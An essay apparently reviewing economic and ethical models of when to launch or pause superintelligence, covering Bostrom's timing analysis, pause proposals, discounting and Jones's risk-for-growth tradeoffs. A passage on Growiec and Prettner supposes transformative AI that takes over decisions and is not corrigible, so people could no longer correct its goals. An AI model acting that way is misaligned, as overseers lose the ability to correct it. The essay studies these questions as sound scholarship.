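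If safety research achieves nothing, slowing AI development can make catastrophe more likely. One proposal would slow development by a year by reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. This would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer. A year's pause at the start would lower the chance by 4.7 points even without safety gains, because the early model is fairly safe during the wait and the computing power that builds up lets the developer pass through the most dangerous levels faster. But if taking steps faster made each one more dangerous (ζ above 1), the burst of progress after the pause could cancel this benefit.

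The best time to pause also depends on how well early lessons carry over to stronger models. In the main scenario, pausing at the start is best. If safety research became three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge became useless, waiting until month nine would be best. Even then, a year's pause starting in month nine would cut the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for one at the start, so the timing would matter much less than pausing at all.

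Gan doesn't put a value on the future, but the delay that a gain in safety would justify can be calculated without one. Reducing the risk from 75% to 8% raises the chance of success from 25% to 92%, which would justify losing almost three-quarters of the era. A year's delay shortens a century-long era by only 1%. The 75% figure is much higher than most estimates, including the medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites. If the risk at full speed were 5% and the plan reduced it by the same proportion, it would fall to about 0.5%. A year's delay would then be worthwhile for any era longer than about 22 years.

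The largest omission in this comparison is the risk that a less careful developer takes the lead during the pause and launches first. Gan represents competition only by the one-year limit. If this risk lowered the chance of a good outcome by more than the safety research raised it, the pause would be a mistake for an era of any length.

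## What changes if only people alive now count?

If only people alive now count, waiting for a safer launch does much more harm, because almost everyone alive today will be dead within a century unless medicine changes radically. Risks that would be reckless on the total view can then be worth taking. Bostrom made this case in February 2026 in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 23 years after arguing in *Astronomical Waste* that safety should come before speed.

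Bostrom compares developing AI to heart surgery for a patient who will die without it, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. The surgery is dangerous, but so is refusing it, just as delaying AI is dangerous when about 170,000 people die every day. The patient also has to decide when to have the surgery, since a better surgeon may be available next year but the disease may kill the patient before then.

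### Launching now or never

Suppose that people must either launch superintelligence today, with a probability p of killing everyone at once, or never launch it. On Bostrom's figures, they can expect 40 more years without it and 1,400 after a good launch. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − p)·1,400 > 40

which is true whenever p is below about 97%. If superintelligence left ageing uncured and people could expect only 60 years, the limit would be 33%. In general, it is 1 − 40/L, where L is life expectancy after a good launch.

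Better years also raise the limit, but they matter much more when the gain in length is small. If life afterwards were ten times as good, the limit would rise from 33% to 93% for a 60-year life, but only from 97.1% to 99.7% for a 1,400-year life.

By the same formula, the smallest chance of success worth gambling on is 40/L. That is about 3% for a 1,400-year life and one in 25,000 for a million-year life.

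### When to launch

People can also wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. As before, m0 and m1 are a person's yearly chances of dying before and after the launch, p0 is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which that risk falls. If the launch comes in t years, Bostrom calculates a person's remaining life expectancy as

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t)·(1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1

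The first term is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the length of life that follows, 1/m1.

Another year of waiting adds a year of ordinary life and lowers the launch risk p by about r·p, which is worth r·p/m1 years. It also carries a chance m0 of missing a future worth (1 − p)/m1 years. The gain and the loss are equal when

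p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

and the risk falls to that level after

t* = (1/r)·ln[p0·(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

years. If t* is negative, the best time to launch is now.

When m1 is very small, this is the launch rule for civilisation with a person's death rate in place of civilisation's yearly risk of destruction. Forty years of remaining life corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year, 25 times the 0.1% risk used earlier for civilisation.

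Suppose the launch risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. The table shows how the answers depend on the length of life after a good launch:

| Life expectancy after a good launch | Highest risk worth taking if the choice is now or never | Best delay if waiting is possible | Risk at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 19.5 years | 6% |
| 100 years | 60% | 13.9 years | 12% |
| 200 years | 80% | 11.2 years | 15% |
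| 400 years | 90% | 10.1 years | 17% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 10,000 years | 99.6% | 9.1 years | 19% |
| Endless | 100% | 9.1 years | 19% |

Once life after the launch lasts more than a few centuries, making it longer hardly changes the best launch date. A longer life increases the loss from dying before the launch and the loss from a failed launch in the same proportion. Only the year of ordinary life gained by waiting keeps a fixed value, which is small next to a life of several centuries. Improving later life has the same effect as lengthening it, so with no discounting, doubling its quality would shorten the 9.4-year wait by only about two months.

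With a 1,400-year life, launching today gives a life expectancy of 700 years, and waiting 9.4 years raises it to about 910. Waiting 38 years, the best delay for civilisation in the earlier example, would lower it to about 560, because most people alive now would die first. Counting only people alive now therefore favours a launch that is much riskier for civilisation. If civilisation also faces a 0.1% yearly danger while it waits, its chance of a good outcome is 81% with a launch after 9.4 years, compared with 95% after 38 years.

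The answer depends much more on how dangerous the launch is and how quickly safety improves. These are some of Bostrom's results for a 1,400-year life:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
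| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

As with the rule for civilisation, long waits make sense only when the launch is very dangerous and safety improves slowly but steadily. The entry in the top row is "never" because, in the now-or-never choice, a 1% chance of 1,400 years is worth 14 years, which is less than the 40 years people already have.

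The model makes waiting look worse than it is by assuming a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. That rate gives the right average of 40 remaining years but puts too many of the deaths early. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's 8 billion people die each year, and the rate for those alive now will rise as they age. The best date depends on the death rate at that time. If that rate were 1% instead of 2.5%, the best delay in the main example would be about 17 years instead of 9.4.

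### A short pause before deployment

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have AGI, Bostrom expects a burst of progress, because they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow after that, as the easier problems run out.

Bostrom's two-phase model separates the years before AGI is ready from any deliberate pause before deploying it. It assumes that risk falls by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, 5 or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. Risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years, and then, at the 5% rate, by less than a quarter of what remains over the next five.

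The following table gives Bostrom's best pauses where risk falls by 5% a year before AGI is ready, and by 5% in the five-year stage. (This version also discounts later years, makes life after the launch twice as good, and allows for some aversion to risk.)

| When AGI is ready | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
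| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The same few numbers recur because the best time to launch is often when progress slows down. Recent forecasts put AGI only a few years away, so the first two rows are the most relevant.

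If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, in the model it is often best to hurry. Suppose AGI is five years away and launching today would carry a 50% risk. The best plan is then to skip the five years, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years once AGI is ready. At 80% risk, it is better to keep the five years and then pause for 2.2 years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he thinks the date of AGI is harder to influence than the length of the pause.

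The advice to hurry depends on getting the same burst of safety progress however rushed the development was, and on the launch being the only danger from AI. Gan's main scenario favours an early pause because systems are dangerous throughout their development. If the developer also moves its research computing to safety, a one-year pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. In both models, a pause of about a year can be very valuable, but they differ in whether anything irreversible can happen before deployment.

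Death rates may also change around the time AGI arrives. Bostrom thinks they are more likely to rise than fall, since almost-general systems could spread biological weapons or set off a war, while new medicines need years of trials. If AGI is ready now and launching it today carries an 80% risk, the best pause is 6.3 years. That falls to 2.6 years if the death rate doubles, and rises to 18 years if the death rate drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old.

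A cure for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would therefore weaken the case for speed. Bostrom gives the example of a 90% fall in age-related decline within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. A LessWrong commenter complained that the paper treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. The complaint is fair, because the now-or-never comparison assumes that people have no other way to live much longer. Bostrom agreed in the comments that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would make longer delays better for people alive now.

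### Learning from safety tests

So far, the people deciding know how dangerous the launch is. In another version, they know only that the risk when AGI becomes ready is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another 20%, they run a test, and the system's chance of failing equals its current risk.

By the time of the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a fail raises it to about 64%. Such tests identify terrible systems fairly well but don't distinguish well between a 10% risk and a 20% risk, since the safer system passes 90% of the time and the riskier one passes 80% of the time.

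The best plan is then a rule for responding to results rather than a fixed date. If AGI is ready now, Bostrom finds that the average wait is 1.4 years for a system whose true risk is 1% and 8.9 years for one whose true risk is 99%. Even the low-risk system has to wait, because nobody knows at first that its risk is low.

Testing can make the average launch earlier or later. In one scenario it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lowers the average launch risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, with faster progress in the five-year stage, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom's measure of expected value rises in every scenario, by at most 3.6%. But the gain depends on whoever is in charge holding back a system that fails its tests, which a company racing its competitors may not do.

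### Age, health and poverty

People with less time left should want an earlier launch. If risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the launch rule gives these delays for a 1,400-year life:

| Years a person can expect without superintelligence | Best delay for that person |
|---|---|
| 60 | 12.7 years |
| 40 | 9.4 years |
| 20 | 4.3 years |
| 10 | 4 months |
| 5 | None |

The real disagreement between young and old is wider than this, because young people's death rates stay low for decades. A 20-year-old whose yearly chance of dying will still be only 0.3% at age 50 should prefer to wait about 30 years.

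Poverty and illness have a similar effect. Someone whose present life is bad gives up less if the launch fails and gains more if it succeeds. Bostrom notes that although poor countries have younger populations, their people have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries. A policy that gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off (prioritarianism) would therefore favour an earlier launch than one that counts everyone's years equally.

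This conclusion depends on counting people as badly off when they have few years left. If the measure is instead how long someone has already lived, the young are worse off, and they have reason to wait. Bostrom rejects this second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of treatment would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it just for having lived less.

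A bigger challenge is the idea that years after about 70 add little to a life. The length of the era would then hardly matter to anyone. A 30-year-old who already expects to reach 70 would gain almost nothing from living to 1,400, and only better years could justify a risky launch. Bostrom thinks this idea confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. If people value life that much when they are old and ill, they would probably value it at least as much when old and healthy.

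### What living people want for the future

Commenters on LessWrong most often objected that living people care about more than their own years, so a calculation that ignores their hopes for their children and for humanity doesn't represent their interests. One commenter compared the paper's viewpoint to a sociopath's, and said that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality.

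Bostrom replied that the paper does consider concern for relatives. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, so the two roughly cancel. He said the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had planned but left out because the paper was already long. He doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of morality, but thinks it is worth working out as one part of a more complicated view.

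They also disagreed about how much people care about future generations. The critic pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present citizens and leave large debts to future ones. Another commenter cited survey research in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad.

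The now-or-never limit can survive some concern for the future. Suppose that humanity will survive if nobody launches, and that someone values its survival as much as V extra years of their own life. The highest risk worth taking becomes

1,360/(1,400 + V)

If V is 40 years, as much as the rest of an ordinary life, the limit is still 94%. It falls to 49% at 1,400 years and to 12% at 10,000. Someone who cares mildly about humanity's future could therefore accept a very high risk if the only alternative were never to launch.

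But the best launch date is more sensitive. One commenter changed the timing model by assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the main example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, that would lengthen the wait from 9.4 years to almost 20 and cut the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. Near its peak, life expectancy changes slowly with the launch date, so a modest sacrifice makes the launch much safer for everyone who comes later.

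### The 97% figure

A second objection is that the 97% limit sounds like a recommendation. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at the launch. A commenter noticed that, under the model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity with certainty to give the other 3% a 1,400-year life, which almost everyone would find horrifying. A 97% chance of killing everyone seems even worse, since the surviving 3% could at least rebuild.

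Bostrom replied that the figure shows only that launching would raise life expectancy on the stated assumptions, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. The simplest model leaves out fairness and the possibility that people value each additional year less, so more complicated models follow it. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers are the same.

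The commenter pointed out that the best launch time in the timing model can still carry a large risk. If a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%. The objection therefore applies to the whole approach of adding up expected years, and dropping the 97% figure would not answer it.

Averages also don't show who benefits. If only a tenth of people got the 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, average life expectancy after a good launch would be 176 years, and the limit would still be 77%. But nine in ten people would be risking their lives for no extra years.

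### Will the paper encourage haste?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom regards the restriction to living people in Bostrom's paper as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for speed while disowning the conclusion. Haggstrom expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Haggstrom also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the support of a solid majority of the world's people. He objects that the paper never mentions consent, and dreads it reaching policymakers.

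Haggstrom is 58, and at that age the launch rule favours a fairly early date. For someone with 25 years left to live and the risks in the main example, the rule gives a wait of about six years. Haggstrom's opposition shows that a person's preferences can differ greatly from the result of adding up their expected years.

Bostrom writes that his paper does not by itself support any particular policy, though he agreed with a commenter that people would plausibly quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. On consent, he said that the patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. This is a better defence of the calculation than of how the paper presents it. The title and introduction mention the restriction to existing people, but the closing advice to move quickly towards AGI doesn't repeat it. If future generations also count, the same kind of model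 can come out in favour of waiting for decades.

Bostrom also has practical objections to pauses, which don't depend on whose years count. A pause that comes too early could use up people's willingness to stop later, when stopping would help more. It could push the work into secret or military programmes. If computers and algorithms kept improving during a pause, progress afterwards could be dangerously sudden. A temporary ban could also become permanent. Bostrom is least worried about a leading company using its head start for extra safety work, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up, though that may take only a few months.

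### Spending money on safety

Counting only living people can also support much more caution than there is now. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much of their income people should give up to make it safer. At the usual American value of $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000). Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

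In Jones's model, people face a single risk of extinction after ten years and can spend part of their income until then to reduce it. In the main case the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Nobody knows these inputs well, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, where mostly the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Giving weight to one future generation, the same size as the present one, raised the average to 18.4%.

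The $10 million figure is the value of an ordinary remaining life, so these results don't depend on anyone living for 1,400 years. If people had 1,400 years left instead of 40 and the value of a life rose 35-fold in proportion, the best share in the main case would rise from 15.8% to about 51% of GDP. The share would only roughly triple because further cuts are painful once people have given up half their income, and by then spending would have removed almost all the risk it can.

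Jones's result is compatible with Bostrom's, because a person can want both an early launch and heavy spending on safety. In an earlier paper, Jones found that fairly large risks from AI can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates. In Bostrom's timing model, faster safety research adds more to life expectancy than choosing the best launch date does. With a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, waiting for the best date instead of launching today raises life expectancy from 700 years to 910. If more spending made the risk fall by 50% a year, the best date would be less than four years away and life expectancy would be about 1,230 years.

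## Do discounting and diminishing returns shorten the horizon that counts?

Discounting can shorten the horizon drastically. If people count each year for 3% less than the one before, an expected life of 1,400 years and a life that never ends are both worth about 33 undiscounted years. With diminishing returns, distant years still count, but each addition of wealth or years is worth less than the last.

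### The effective horizon

Pure time discounting means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. At a yearly rate ρ, a year of life t years from now has weight e^(−ρt). If ρ is 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for 5% as much as one now, and one three centuries from now counts for about 0.01% as much.

A person with a constant death rate m1 also has only an e^(−m1·t) chance of being alive then. Multiplying the two gives e^(−(m1 + ρ)·t), and adding this up over all future years gives

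effective horizon = 1/(m1 + ρ)

This is the formula for life expectancy with the discount rate added to the death rate. It gives the number of undiscounted years that a discounted future is worth:

| Yearly discount rate | 40-year life | 1,400-year life | 100,000-year life | Endless life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1,400 | 100,000 | No limit |
| 0.1% | 38 | 583 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 29 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
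| 3% | 18 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 5% | 13 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The same happens to a civilisation. At a 3% discount rate, an era of 100 years is worth 31.7 years and an era of a billion years is worth 33.3. Increasing D by seven powers of ten therefore raises the value by only 5%. The result depends mainly on the discount rate, and lowering it from 3% to 0.1% makes a billion-year era worth 30 times as much.

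Discounting also overturns the case for very long delays. Without it, a one-percentage-point gain in safety could justify waiting 10 million years if the era lasted a billion. At a 3% discount rate, the effective horizon is about 33 years, so the same gain justifies waiting only about four months. A 33-year horizon would also fall below both of Clancy's thresholds for pausing science.

All of this assumes that each year is equally good. If value grows by a proportion g each year, the horizon becomes 1/(m1 + ρ − g), so growth of 1% would lengthen it from 33 years to 48. If g is at least m1 + ρ, the total is infinite.

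### Should later years count for less?

People often have good reasons to prefer a benefit sooner. They may not live to enjoy it later, they may be richer by then and need it less, or they could invest it in the meantime. Pure time preference is the impatience that remains after allowing for these reasons. Bostrom excludes the chance of dying from the discount rate because the model's death rates already account for it.

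How a singularity changes the value people place on the future depends on why they discount it. Someone who cares little about the year 2200 because they expect to be dead should care a great deal more once medicine can keep them alive, but someone who discounts at 3% for its own sake will still value an endless life at about 33 undiscounted years. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that a constant background risk of extinction has the same effect as a higher discount rate, provided that the decision about AI doesn't change that risk. That condition may not hold, because reducing other risks is one of the main things people hope superintelligence will do.

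Philosophers called time neutralists think that pure discounting is irrational. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, defends a rate of zero as the standard. When a later year arrives, it will be as good to live through as this one, so its date seems a poor reason to care less about it. Yudkowsky (2008) also opposed discounting in *Against discount rates*. Compounding makes the consequences of discounting hard to accept. At 3% a year, preventing one death today is worth as much as preventing 20 deaths in a century, or about 10 trillion in a thousand years.

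A commenter on *Against discount rates* replied that people do care less about those who live at other times. Many of our ancestors wanted us to remember and revere them, and we could, but we mostly don't. The commenter suggested a bargain in which people today invest for future generations, who remember them in return. Our neglect of our ancestors' wishes is good evidence about how people behave, but time neutralists can accept it and still think the behaviour is a mistake.

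The best argument for discounting one's own future is that less of oneself will be around to enjoy it. Memories fade and personalities change, so a person may be only loosely connected to whoever bears their name in 500 years. *Book review*, a discussion of the philosopher Meghan Sullivan's *Time Biases*, uses this argument against Sullivan's rejection of all time discounting. The reviewer regards the self of ten years from now as perhaps 75% "me", and thinks this discount is low enough to be hard to tell from none in many contexts. But it could remove almost all the value of a very long life. If the connection kept weakening at that pace, the discount rate would be 2.9% a year, and a 1,400-year life would be worth only as much as 34 undiscounted years.

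Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, agrees that this is the best justification but argues that its standard version leads to a form of discounting that others can exploit. That version counts both direct psychological connections and the unbroken chain of such connections linking a person to every later self as reasons to care about one's future. If the direct connections fade over time but the chain does not, the weight on future years falls quickly at first and then levels off, so the discount rate is not constant.

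A discount rate that changes with delay can cost someone money. Suppose a person gives a benefit t years away the weight 1/(1 + t). They prefer 15 good days in 15 years to 10 good days in 10 years, because 15/16 is more than 10/11. Ten years later, the choice is between 10 days at once and 15 days in five years. These are now worth 10 and 2.5, so the person wants to switch back. A trader could charge them for both changes of mind. According to *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, Paul Samuelson proposed a constant rate for simplicity, but it also avoids these reversals. Greene accepts Craig Callender's view that changing rates are permissible if any discounting is, but denies that any discounting is permissible.

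Bostrom mentions a similar danger for AI. People who discount the immediate future very steeply might plan to launch superintelligence on a certain date, postpone the launch when that date came, and do the same at each new date.

D also matters again when the discount rate changes over time. If the unbroken chain gave every later year at least 10% of full weight, and the other 90% faded by 3% a year, a 1,400-year life would be worth about 169 years at full weight, mostly because of the 10% that never fades.

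A person's weakening connection to their future self is a reason to discount only their own later years. Someone born in 2300 will be as closely connected to their own life as people are now. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden 2024) therefore separates the rate at which people discount their own futures from the rate at which a government discounts the welfare of later generations. The second can be close to zero even if the first is not. On the total view, then, discounting needs a defence other than the argument from personal identity.

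### What impatience does to the launch date

Discounting greatly reduces what a person could gain from superintelligence. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a successful launch raises the value of someone's future from 18 years to 33, or 1.8 times as much, compared with 35 times as much without discounting. In Bostrom's now-or-never choice, discounting at this rate lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97% to 44%.

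If people can wait for a safer launch, the best time becomes the point at which the risk has fallen to

p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r)

where m0 is the death rate before the launch and r is the rate of safety progress. A higher discount rate lowers this figure, so people should wait longer. A failed launch takes away the next few decades, which keep much of their weight, while a good one adds centuries that now count for little.

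But impatience also makes waiting for a better life more costly. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to the example in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year:

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best delay | Risk at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 3% discounting, later life twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
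| The same, with diminishing returns to life-years | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting hastens the launch whenever life afterwards is more than 1 + (m0 − m1)/r times as good as life now. In this example the threshold is 1.23, so an improvement of about a quarter is enough to reverse the effect of discounting. Bostrom finds that further improvements shorten the best delay by less and less. If later life were ten times as good, the best delay would be 4.1 years, and no improvement could bring it below 3.6 years.

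The last row allows for people valuing each additional year less than the one before. Bostrom raises the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, which corresponds to a curvature of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling the total then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would accept a gamble between doubling their future and dying at once only if the chance of doubling were at least 60%. An alternative formula for diminishing returns gives broadly similar dates but leads to more cautious choices when the possible gain is very large.

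Together, the three changes move the best date only from 9.4 years to 8.4, because they partly offset each other. The now-or-never limit is much more sensitive to them.

Discounting matters more if medicine has already cured ageing. Suppose people had the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds before superintelligence was launched, and that superintelligence would only make life twice as good. With no discounting, they should wait about 47 years, since they could expect to live to enjoy a safer launch. With a 3% discount rate, they should wait about 14 years, and their main reason to hurry would be impatience rather than the risk of death.

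### How much risk is economic growth worth?

Bostrom's patient gains mostly extra years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) starts with people who gain only wealth and asks how long they should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone.

In the simplest version, running the AI for T years makes consumption per person grow at a yearly rate g, with a yearly chance δ of extinction. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. People either die or consume the higher amount forever. With N people, a discount rate ρ and a starting consumption of c0, expected welfare is

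e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c0·e^(gT))

where u(c) is the utility of a year in which a person consumes c, and death counts as zero. N and ρ multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best choice of T. A planner who cares about a billion years and one who cares about thirty would run the AI for the same time.

Another year of AI raises consumption by the proportion g and adds a chance δ of losing everything. It is worthwhile as long as

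u(c)/(c·u′(c)) < g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption (u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption). In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the left side is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because extra money adds less happiness and life itself gets better.

How fast it rises depends on how quickly the returns to consumption diminish. Jones uses the utility function

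u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

in which a higher γ means faster-diminishing returns and ū sets the value of being alive. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c. If today's consumption counts as 1, utility is then 6 + log c, which can grow without limit. When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better.

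Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction. People should run it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption:

| Returns to consumption | Time running the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

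If the risk is 2% a year instead, g/δ is 5. That is below 6, so people should never turn the AI on, whichever γ is right. Jones chose both risk figures only as illustrations, so this sharp change is more informative than the dates in the table.

Poorer people would choose differently. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption, and would accept the 2% risk for about five years. Jones notes that the rich and the cautious have the most reason to object to such gambles.

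### Why longer lives justify more risk

Jones's second model has a single extinction risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% yearly death rate. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The effective discount rate, before adding the death rate, is 1%. These are the highest risks worth taking:

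| Returns to consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The third column shows how little even infinite wealth is worth when returns diminish quickly. With γ at 2, present utility is six-sevenths of the maximum, so only a seventh is left to gain. Ordinary growth would eventually provide half of that gain, after discounting. The other half, a fourteenth of the maximum, is the 7.1% in the table.

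Longer lives don't run into this ceiling, because a lower death rate and a risk of extinction both change a person's chance of being alive. With a discount rate of 1% a year, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the effective horizon from 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years, to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67. People can therefore accept up to a 25% risk of extinction even if they gain no wealth. Reducing the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old would raise this figure to 46%, and abolishing death would raise it only to 50%, because future years would still be discounted.

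A planner who discounts less should usually be more careful about extinction, and in Jones's model this holds if AI brings only wealth. With γ at 2, lowering the effective discount rate (before the death rate is added) from 1% to −0.45% cuts the highest risk worth taking for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. The rate can be negative because Jones subtracts the birth rate. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the limit from 30% to 91%. At the lower discount rate, the effective horizon is 182 years without AI and 2,000 years with it.

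Much of this result comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Jones also gives an example without endless growth, in which a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve this. But if Earth could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived would stay the same. On the total view, the case for taking large risks to extend life therefore depends on having room for more people, although the case based on benefits to people alive now does not.

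Houlden first adds 2% yearly economic growth without AI to the simpler model. This gives people less reason to run the AI, and in the case most affected, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden then considers a six-month pause that reduces the AI's yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises expected welfare by up to 3.3% when returns diminish slowly and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the other cases it lowers expected welfare, in some by around 0.4%, because the benefits of growth arrive later.

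### If extinction comes later

Jones assumes that all the risk comes at the start. Growiec and Prettner also consider AI that seems safe at first and causes extinction later. They study transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable job better than people, and assume that it takes over the important decisions. Even if its goals are good at that point, it may not be corrigible, meaning people could no longer correct those goals if they turned out to be wrong.

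They measure the value of the future as

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · M(t) · u(C(t)) dt

summed over all future time, where C(t) is consumption after t years and M(t) is the chance that humanity has survived until then. If M(t) levels off above zero, humanity has some chance of lasting forever. If it falls to zero, extinction is certain eventually.

Without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, so no amount of growth could make up for certain extinction, even a million years from now. But any constant background risk, however small, also makes extinction certain eventually. With discounting, the date of extinction matters more than whether it is certain.

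In their main case, AI raises economic growth from 1.75% a year to 30%, the discount rate is 3% and the curvature of utility, Jones's γ, is 1.5. A planner should then accept AI only within these limits:

| How extinction could happen | Limit |
|---|---|
| A chance of extinction at once | 0.28% |
| Certain extinction at a later date | No sooner than 196 years |
| A chance of extinction after 50 years | 1.2% |
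| A yearly risk that rises with consumption and then levels off | 0.009% a year |

Growth at 30% adds only about 0.28% to the discounted value of the future, so the planner will accept losing at most that much. Everything after year 196 is worth e^(−0.03 × 196), or 0.28% of the total. Everything after year 50 is worth 22%, so a 1.2% chance of losing it is nearly the same expected loss, about 0.27%. The planner rejects AI almost entirely if the yearly risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption.

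Growth is worth far more with logarithmic utility. The planner would then accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction, or certain extinction after 42 years. Growiec and Prettner write that more patient people would accept a higher immediate risk, but their results support this only when utility has no ceiling. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 45% to 88% with logarithmic utility, but lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08% in the main case, where utility has a ceiling.

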